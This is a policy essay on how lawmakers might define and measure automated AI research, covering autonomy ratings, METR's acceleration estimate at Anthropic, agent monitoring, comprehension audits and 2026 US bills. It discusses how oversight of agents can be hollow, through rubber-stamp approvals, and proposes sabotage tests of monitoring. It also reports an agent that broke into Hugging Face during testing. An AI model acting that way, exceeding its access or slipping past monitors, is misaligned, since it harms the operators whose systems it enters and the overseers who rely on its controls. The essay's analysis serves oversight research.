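A legislator could regulate AI research once it becomes sufficiently automated, regardless of who does it, instead of setting a threshold for training compute. The fifth premise of the inseparability argument is that this cannot work, because automation increases gradually and nothing marks the point where a rule should begin.

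"Degree of automation" can mean autonomy (who makes the decisions and who checks the results) or effect (how much faster AI advances because of AI's help). An agent that runs a thousand badly designed experiments over a weekend with nobody watching has great autonomy but almost no effect, whereas a chatbot can have a very large effect with little autonomy if a single suggestion lets a scientist halve the cost of training. Autonomy should matter more to people who fear that humans will lose control of AI research, and effect to those who fear that society will have too little time to react.

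### Who decides and who checks

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. They sorted the papers by what the system improves, which may be its behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator that scores it or the research process itself. They also asked who validates each improvement, and distinguished three arrangements:

- Human in the loop: a person reviews every change.
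- Human on the loop: an automatic signal, such as a set of tests, judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
- Closed loop: the system produces, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the papers have a human supervising the AI. Autonomy isn't continuous in every respect, because a person's approval for a change is often either required or not. An inspector can check whether an agent can alter a training script before anyone approves the change. However, a manager who approves 500 changes in an afternoon without reading them is still formally in the loop. The same approval arrangements exist outside AI research.

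Chen and colleagues draw another line, between improvement against a fixed outside test and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system can also change the test. Ordinary software would probably cross this line less often. But hardly any of the systems in the survey change the test, so a rule limited to those that do would miss most of what agents now do at frontier developers. Practice inside those companies could be more advanced, since outsiders know only what the companies publish.

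Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have developed a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. They also find that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI automates, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. Figures on the last two would be better evidence of autonomy than the share of code that AI writes, because they reflect whether people or AI choose what to try.

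In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations makes sense because the same model can be a supervised assistant on one project and an unsupervised researcher on another.

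These ways of judging autonomy can lead to different conclusions about the same company. If agents chose every experiment and people approved every result, people would count as in control under a rule based on who validates the work, but not under one based on who sets the agenda.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents a prototype R&D Automation Index, an attempt to reduce autonomy to a single number using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on internal work records, including Slack messages. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to level 4, at which a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more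 than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found none that was fully autonomous.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Claude might overrate its own contribution, or overlook help that a colleague gave in an unrecorded conversation.

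If the method stayed the same, the rise since February is better evidence than the 26% itself, but it may exaggerate how much changed. If many tasks were just below the border between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all into "leads".

"Supervises" can also mean anything from careful reading to an occasional glance. At Anthropic, for example, an automatic monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Since it flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. Staff also look at their own agents' work, so total human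 attention is larger, but nobody has published how much larger.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the research priorities. The length of a task is easier to measure than whether an AI "leads" it, because a tester can time a skilled person doing the same job. But an agent that moves a payroll system, if that would take a skilled person three days, has just as much autonomy, and only the word "research" excludes it from the definition.

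*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither company has said which values of its published metrics would trigger limits. It also notes that AI can "lead" a task, as the scale defines it, without the supervisor understanding what it did.

### Company thresholds for the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

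In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind considered both how much the AI does alone and how much it speeds research. A model could reach OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind had one level for AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

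Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell when a company has crossed such a line. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company.

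METR had access to internal benchmark scores, including those of three unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

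Research can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that the company had not simply started increasing its training compute more quickly. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The wording of a threshold therefore matters. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The company would then be close to a doubling overall but further from a doubling due to AI. METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether either doubling has happened.

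METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that they had, but accepts that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A law with a similar threshold would have to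 specify which of these counts.

The benchmark figure also has weaknesses that better statistics would not remove. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even a reliable doubling would not show that R_AI, the reproduction number for gains in research ability, is above 1, because AI assistance could raise the pace once without making it keep rising. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that assessment.

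### Why faster work is not equally faster research

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

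Even if the staff are right about their own work, research as a whole could speed up far less. Suppose a project takes ten days, and AI makes eight of those days' work four times as fast. The eight days shrink to two, but the other two days stay the same, so the project now takes four days and runs 2.5 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work time s times as fast, the whole runs

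1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. This assumes that the steps follow one another and that the amount of work stays the same. However fast the AI becomes, the remaining two days limit the gain to five times.

The same formula shows how a twelvefold and a twofold speed-up could both be real. If staff work took up 55% of a project's duration and waiting for experiments to finish took up the rest, making the staff 12 times as fast would make the project about twice as fast.

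Anthropic's Index figure of 26% can't be used in the formula, because the Index does not measure work time. If 26% of the work time disappeared completely, the project would take 7.4 days, about 1.35 times as fast. But a task that Claude leads still takes time, including some of a supervisor's, and Claude also speeds up tasks on which it only collaborates. The 1.35 is therefore neither an estimate of Anthropic's speed-up nor an upper limit on it.

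Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to the large increase in code at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase total output only up to a limit. For instance, if half of the original work time went to tasks other than coding, no coding tool could more than double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase would then suggest that the company is producing code it would not previously have thought worth writing.

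Experts also disagree about how much staff productivity would have to rise to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which implies about a fortyfold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds that implausible, and guesses that making researchers' work five times as fast would be enough. By its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the figure at around eight. A regulator who tried to limit the pace of progress by capping staff productivity would have to choose a cap somewhere between fivefold and fortyfold, with little evidence to guide the choice.

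### Records that could replace a single number

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the oversight of research, since they expect no single metric to be adequate. Several concern facts that a company can record as it works:

- the actions its AI systems may take without human approval
- how researchers divide their time, including time spent on oversight
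- the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects
- the part AI plays in important decisions, such as whether to start a training run
- spending on computing power as a share of all research spending

The list of permissions is probably the most useful of these for a rule about autonomy. An inspector can read it before anything goes wrong and compare it with what the software allows. Seeing on the list that agents may start large training runs without approval would tell an inspector more than an average autonomy rating of 3.4.

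Spending is easier to audit but harder to interpret, because the share that goes to computing would rise whether a company replaced researchers with agents or kept every researcher and bought chips for a very large training run. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, AI taking a larger role in important decisions while defects in its work become more common would be more worrying than either trend alone.

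They also propose an experiment in which researchers give the same tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams, and compare the results. If the AI systems did better alone, this would suggest that more automation was possible. In another proposed experiment, companies would tell an AI system to sabotage a copy of their research process and see how often their monitoring caught it. This would test oversight directly, although an AI system told to cause sabotage may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

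Bodkin and colleagues argue that a company using such metrics must still decide what value is too high. They would instead test whether people still understand the work. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor selects a contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. The auditor studies the records, then spends perhaps ninety minutes questioning the people responsible. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer.

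At least one person in the group must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process in depth, and to discuss the results competently. Nobody has to explain the inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. The contribution passes, passes with conditions or fails. If it fails, the team must stop developing it and hold any release that depends on it until they have corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything.

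Auditing a small random sample can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. When failures are that rare, the auditor would need warning signs, such as large changes that nobody discussed, to decide where to look.

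A comprehension audit would give a company a definite reason to stop without requiring anyone to decide how much automation is too much. The auditor also would not have to separate AI research from product work, since a contribution includes anything that changes the company's products or beliefs. But the result still depends on an examiner's judgement, and a team can pass even if it automates heavily. It could leave every experiment to agents, study the results carefully and still pass, even if its research was advancing ten times as fast as before. Comprehension audits address the loss of human understanding but would do little about the loss of time to react.

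### Whether a continuum can have a legal limit

How much an AI does alone and how much it speeds research both vary continuously, but that by itself is a weak reason to think no rule can draw a line. Driving speed is continuous too, and speed limits work even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, because people agree about what speed is and cameras can measure it accurately.

AI research automation has no instrument as precise as a speed camera. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could plausibly be on either side of a threshold of 2. Ratings of autonomy have no published margin of error. Regulators could start to establish one by having separate teams rate the same sample of sessions and checking how often they agreed.

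A more serious problem is that the easiest things to measure may have little to do with the danger. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher, interviewed by Field and colleagues, who said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less connected it is to the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, the share of merged code written by AI is fairly concrete, but it is a poor measure of how fast research is advancing.

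Laws often accept an imperfect measure of this kind. A blood alcohol limit doesn't measure how badly each person drives, but a driver can't lower the reading without becoming more sober. Autonomy ratings are easier to manipulate. A company could add an approval button at several points in an agent's task, have an employee press it without reading anything, and claim that the AI now only "collaborates".

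According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text, so lower is better. Different companies could calculate it on the same secret collection of text, which would make cheating harder. But it would miss most gains from reinforcement learning or a better harness, and it would not show how much of an improvement was due to AI.

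Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement". He proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. A regulator could measure the wait by dates, without estimating the model's autonomy or its effect on research, but someone would still have to decide which work counts as helping to build the next model.

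### Who could take the measurements

Outsiders can use public sources to estimate some of the quantities Chan and colleagues list, such as how many researchers a company has and how it divides its computing power. They have much less chance of measuring how much AI speeds up AI development, which Anthropic itself says can't be determined from public benchmarks. Delays before release make this harder. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was 1.9 times, partly because it included newer models that the public had not seen.

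Giving outside assessors access solves only part of this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but not against showing them to a regulator bound by confidentiality. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that companies report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

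The inspector's independence also matters. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic also chose to invite METR. A legal right of entry would remove this dependence on the companies, but there would still be disagreement over what the evidence means, since METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

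### Whether the line would move

A limit on autonomy would cover more ordinary work each year, even if its wording stayed the same. In early 2026, a rule for tasks that AI "leads" would have applied to less than 1% of the research at Anthropic. As agents improve, the same level of autonomy will become normal for payroll repairs, web shops and customer complaints. Lawmakers could keep ordinary users out by applying the limit only to AI research at frontier developers, but then autonomy would only determine which research faces the limit, not distinguish research from other work.

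Lawmakers could also define high autonomy relative to what is usual at the time. That would spare ordinary users, but a frontier developer could then fully automate its research without crossing the line if everyone else automated their work at the same rate.

A limit on how much AI speeds up research similarly depends on the baseline it uses. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles in one year, doubles again in the next and then holds steady. In the third year, AI would be advancing four times as fast as it did originally, but a rule that updated its baseline annually would register no acceleration. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but models eventually score close to full marks on the old benchmarks, so regulators would have to extend the old scale to harder tests while keeping its units the same size.

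## Definitions in bills and proposals, tested on the five users

Most members of Congress who want to control self-improving AI haven't proposed a number, so they haven't had to choose a baseline. They describe what they fear in a phrase and leave a future agency to work out the details. By December 2026 their proposals ranged from a monitoring programme to prison sentences of up to 20 years, and Congress had passed none of them.

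The wording could still change, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Many probably will, since Democrats sponsor most of the bills and won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

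### The proposals and their marks

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September by sharing a summary with the broadcaster CNBC. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes a ban on any model that recursively improves itself or that independently alters its main goals, its containment or the controls for shutting it down. This definition depends on what a model does to itself. Developers would have to wait for federal safeguards and a new agency's approval. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill and Stan had not seen it, so only the reported wording can be tested.

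The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is further along. Sanders introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 and Casar a day later as H.R. 10538, and both versions went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill. The first of the six characteristics listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and ...", so the bill's test for AI research is what a system can do.

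The same bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The House version applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. The provision doesn't distinguish between research done by people and research done by AI.

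The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Khanna consulted about his bill, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft, which has no legal force, would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances toward artificial general intelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The prohibition depends on the subject and likely effect of the research, so a scientist working on paper could violate it without using any AI.

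The mildest proposal is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, it would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves. When frontier developers work with federal evaluators, the evaluators could ask for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Under the bill, whom evaluators can ask depends on the developer's identity, and the degree of automation is only something they measure.

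### Verdicts on the five users

The table shows whether each proposal would apply to the five users' agent work. The results for the ban on precursor characteristics are based on the assumption that today's best models have the listed capability, as the bill's sponsors believe.

| Proposal | A: bank | B: doctoral student | C: open-source library | D: complaints start-up | E: frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
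| Khanna's ban on self-improving models | No | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on precursor characteristics | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's pause above 10²⁵ operations | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| MIRI's research prohibition | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Whitesides's monitoring | No | No | No | No | Doubtful |

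It is unclear whether Khanna's wording covers D and E, the two users it is most important to tell apart. User D's agent rewrites its own prompts and tools after each failure, so it improves itself. But the reported ban applies to models, and the model underneath D's agent never changes. User E's agents do change models, but usually the next model rather than the one they run on, so a strict reader could say that nothing at E improves itself. The ban could apply to both users, either or neither, depending on whether a "model" includes its harness and whether "itself" includes a successor.

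Khanna could settle the point about successors by defining self-improvement as a process that feeds back into itself. That definition would cover E and also AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini, where engineers chose the problem and the gain was a 1% cut in training time.

Common Dreams adds a condition about human involvement, describing Khanna's target as AI capable of improving itself and modifying its objectives "without human input". This version would not cover a model that improved itself but left its objectives alone, while Stan's version, which uses "or" instead of "and", would. Khanna's own descriptions vary too. He told NBC that he meant "AI that can train itself", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Two weeks earlier, he had spoken of AI able to "improve itself and exceed human capability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge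 criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). That description would exempt a system until it was better than people.

"Without human input" is hard to apply because every agent starts from somebody's instruction. If that instruction counts as input, the phrase describes no system. If only input during the work counts, it describes the agent of the complaints start-up (D), which rewrites itself while the staff do other things. It still wouldn't describe the agents of the frontier developer (E), because E's staff set the overall direction, and a frontier developer can always name a person who chose the goal, allocated the chips or read the results. A usable version would name the step at which a person has to be involved, such as choosing an experiment or approving a change to the training code.

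Under the ban on precursor characteristics, it is unclear whether users A to D "possess" or "deploy" an agent they rent over the internet. The answer would make little practical difference to them, because the supplier certainly deploys the agent and would have to withdraw it. The same model that can automate AI research also repairs the bank's data pipeline, so banning the capability stops both AI research and ordinary use, and Sanders and Casar avoid having to separate them.

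How much the ban stops depends on what "automate" means. If it means automating the whole research process, no publicly disclosed system qualifies, since none sets its own research agenda. Claude probably qualifies already if automating a large part is enough. The sponsors seem to use this broader meaning, since they claim in their press release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". But Khanna, who also supports the bill and says it would target self-improving AI, told NBC that nobody can build that technology yet.

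"Greatly accelerate" would be no easier to apply. According to Reason, people could debate whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly". A developer could also reach any given speed-up with people approving every step, so this half of the clause covers much more than Casar did when he described the target as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

User D's position under the pause depends on what counts as "modifying" an advanced system. The start-up never retrains the model, which may well be above 10²⁵ operations, but its agent changes the prompts and tools that determine what the model can do. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from before the bill's introduction, Sanders and Casar counted any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant abilities as superintelligent. If a new harness counts as a modification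 under that definition, it is hard to see why it wouldn't count as one during the pause. User B could continue only because her model is small. A student who fine-tuned a large open model for a medical project would have to stop.

It is unclear whether MIRI's prohibition covers B's and C's work, because that work could have effects they don't intend. B mostly applies known methods, which isn't research toward general intelligence, but her thesis might include a cheaper way to train any model. C's faster routines reduce the cost of training for everyone who uses his library, including frontier developers. An official could reasonably call either person's work ordinary engineering or a contribution to more powerful AI. The prohibition clearly covers E's work, however many people approve the experiments, so it is harder to evade than a rule based on automation.

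User E is the only uncertain case under Whitesides's bill. The sponsor's description ties the request for figures to testing agreements with the government, so a developer that declined to sign one might have nothing to report.

PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems* points to a Forbes column by Lance Eliot about efforts to regulate "AI-builds-AI", a still broader phrase that the column describes as using AI to advance AI. A moratorium worded that way would make User B one of the clearest offenders, because her agent builds an AI model, however small. It would also cover any machine-learning course that let students use a coding agent.

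Casar's latest idea would depend even more on an undefined term. In November he called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term once and doesn't define it.

### Combining marks

The last step of the inseparability argument is that, because no mark is good enough, every control must either miss its target or catch much legitimate use. It doesn't follow if marks work better together. A legislator could, for example, define automated frontier research as a project that meets all of these conditions:

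- A large frontier developer carries it out or pays for it.
- Its results go into the design or training of a frontier model.
- Agents can start or change experiments before a person has reviewed them.

This definition excludes users A, B and D because they are neither frontier developers nor paid by one. It normally excludes user C for the same reason, although the developers' training software may depend on his library. It could cover him if a frontier developer started to fund his work and he let his agent run its own experiments. At E, the definition covers the research agents but not the agents that fix the billing system or a scientist who asks a chatbot to check her algebra. None of the proposals in the table distinguishes between these uses within the company.

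Requiring several marks together means a rule covers fewer projects by mistake but misses more of the ones it should cover. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 projects are the kind a legislator wants to control. Each of three marks applies to 90% of those and 10% of the rest, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Target projects covered | Other projects covered |
|---|---|---|
| One mark | 90 | 9,990 |
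| Any two of the three | 97 | About 2,800 |
| All three | 73 | About 100 |

Requiring all three marks rather than one removes 99% of the mistaken coverage but raises the number of missed targets from 10 to 27. Real marks don't err independently. Larger companies, for instance, tend to use more chips, so adding a chip-count mark to a size mark helps less than the table suggests. Even so, a combination can be far more precise than any one of its marks.

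The conditions in the AI Kill Switch Act are each sensible enough alone, but together they appear to exclude the incident behind the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system is covered only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train, earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and is offered to third parties. A reportable incident must also occur outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

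The combined definition of automated frontier research also has gaps. It excludes a government laboratory with no revenue and an independent start-up whose discovery a frontier developer later buys. It may exclude exploratory work that nobody has yet connected to a particular model. It would exclude a team that reviews every experiment, even if AI's suggestions made the team's research ten times as fast, so the definition is of little use to people who worry mainly about the pace of progress.

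Like a general ban, it covers agents that train a frontier model to deceive less. Exempting safety research would give developers a reason to relabel other post-training work as safety research.

### Approval in name only

A developer could most easily avoid the combined definition with rubber-stamp approvals, which could also lower an autonomy rating. If E's agents proposed 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day and one employee approved them all, he would have about 14 seconds to open and review each one. His approvals would also distort the figures on unreviewed work that evaluators could request under Whitesides's bill. A rule about AI acting "without human input" would be even easier to avoid, since one person typing a weekly instruction would probably count as human input.

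The company could also keep a careful reviewer but have her approve more at once. She might spend two days studying a research plan before signing it, but if the plan lets agents run 10,000 experiments over the next month and choose each one based on the last, she has reviewed almost none of the decisions. A definition would need to specify that approval covers a single experiment, or a set of experiments with fixed limits on cost and purpose.

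An inspector could test whether approval is real by inserting, say, 20 defective changes among the agents' proposals and counting how many the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who normally caught even one fault in five would have only about a 1% chance of missing all 20, so missing them all would be strong evidence that nobody was reading the proposals. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would go further and test whether the team can explain the finished work.

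Legislators could also reverse the burden of proof, so that work counts as automated unless the developer can show that a person understood it and was free to reject it. Developers would then lose most of the benefit of appointing someone to approve work in name only. But honest companies would also have to keep evidence of ordinary supervision, which is reasonable to ask of a few frontier developers but not of every business with a coding agent. Even then, a conscientious reviewer may come to trust an agent that is nearly always right, and no definition can specify exactly when she has begun approving its work out of habit.

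### How much precision each control needs

Whether these gaps and mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to the people a rule covers. Let b be the benefit of applying a control to one genuine case, c the cost of applying it to one legitimate project, and p the share of covered projects that are genuine. The benefits exceed the costs when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means that p must be greater than

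c / (b + c)

With invented values, a reporting duty might bring a benefit of 20 for each genuine case and do 1 unit of harm to each legitimate project, so it would be worthwhile even if only one in twenty covered projects were genuine. For a licence that delays work by months, the values might be 60 and 40, so at least 40% would have to be genuine. A criminal ban might bring a benefit of 100, but if sending an innocent researcher to prison counts as a harm of 900, at least nine in ten would have to be genuine. People will disagree about the values, and most would not average a wrongful conviction against the benefits at all. Still, almost any reasonable values would rank the three controls in the same order by the share of genuine cases each requires.

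The proposals don't follow that order. Whitesides's bill could work with a rough definition, because including product engineering would at worst add some irrelevant figures. Audits cost more, but an auditor can exclude irrelevant projects once she has seen them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources. According to Lau and colleagues, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to add disclosure and audits specifically for recursive self-improvement.

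An access limit needs a more precise definition because a mistaken refusal immediately interrupts someone's work. It can still tolerate some errors if another model answers instead and the user knows, as with Claude Fable 5. A licensing requirement is harder to justify with a loose definition. Khanna's proposed agency would license the training and deployment of models, and if that requirement extended to User B, finishing a doctorate could depend on when an official approved the licence.

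The Sanders and Casar bill attaches the heaviest penalty to some of the vaguest wording. A person who recklessly breached certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. User C knows that frontier developers could use his library, and a prosecutor might argue that anything that makes training faster "could lead to" superintelligence. The argument is strained and might well fail, but C would have to decide whether to publish his next update before any court had ruled on it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

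A legislator who wants severe penalties can attach them to a more definite act. Khanna's plan, as Stan reports it, would apply criminal penalties to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to those who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. A jury would not have to decide whether the model was improving itself, because the agency would already have decided what needed authorization. Similarly, under the Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, and it would have trouble claiming it didn't know about the order.

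This arrangement still requires the difficult judgement, but gives it to an agency that can ask questions, hear objections and correct a mistake before anyone faces punishment. It works only if the agency has the information and expertise to judge well, and if companies can appeal. The inseparability argument remains persuasive against a criminal ban without this step, because even the combined definition depends on contestable judgements about purpose and review. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report.

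### Whether to write the thresholds now

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies instead of models, doubts that policymakers can now design good standards for automated AI research. House Speaker Mike Johnson was blunter, telling CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. The 2026 bills give these doubts some support. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence but not recursive self-improvement, and the Kill Switch Act seems not to cover the incident that prompted it.

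Those who want rules ready in advance reply that waiting has risks too. Khanna argues that governments should act before companies can build AI that trains itself. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Whitesides presents his bill as a response to that statement.

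The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ball's doubt applies most to a permanent definition with criminal penalties, since a mistake in the wording would be harmful and slow to correct. The case for preparing now is strongest for measurement, because a regulator who wants to know in 2028 whether research has sped up will need figures from 2026, and nobody can time the tasks or count the unreviewed experiments afterwards. Congress could require those records now, have an agency publish draft thresholds and test them on past projects, and hold off on licences or bans until the agency knows how often the thresholds misclassify projects.

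Such a schedule would be too slow if a dangerous acceleration came first. Legislators could guard against that with an emergency power that depends on a finding of danger rather than a definition of research. The FRONTIER Act already contains one, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". But the secretary would need to recognize that risk in time. Trahan's planned disclosure duties would help, though by 26 November she had released only a section-by-section outline of the bill's new version.
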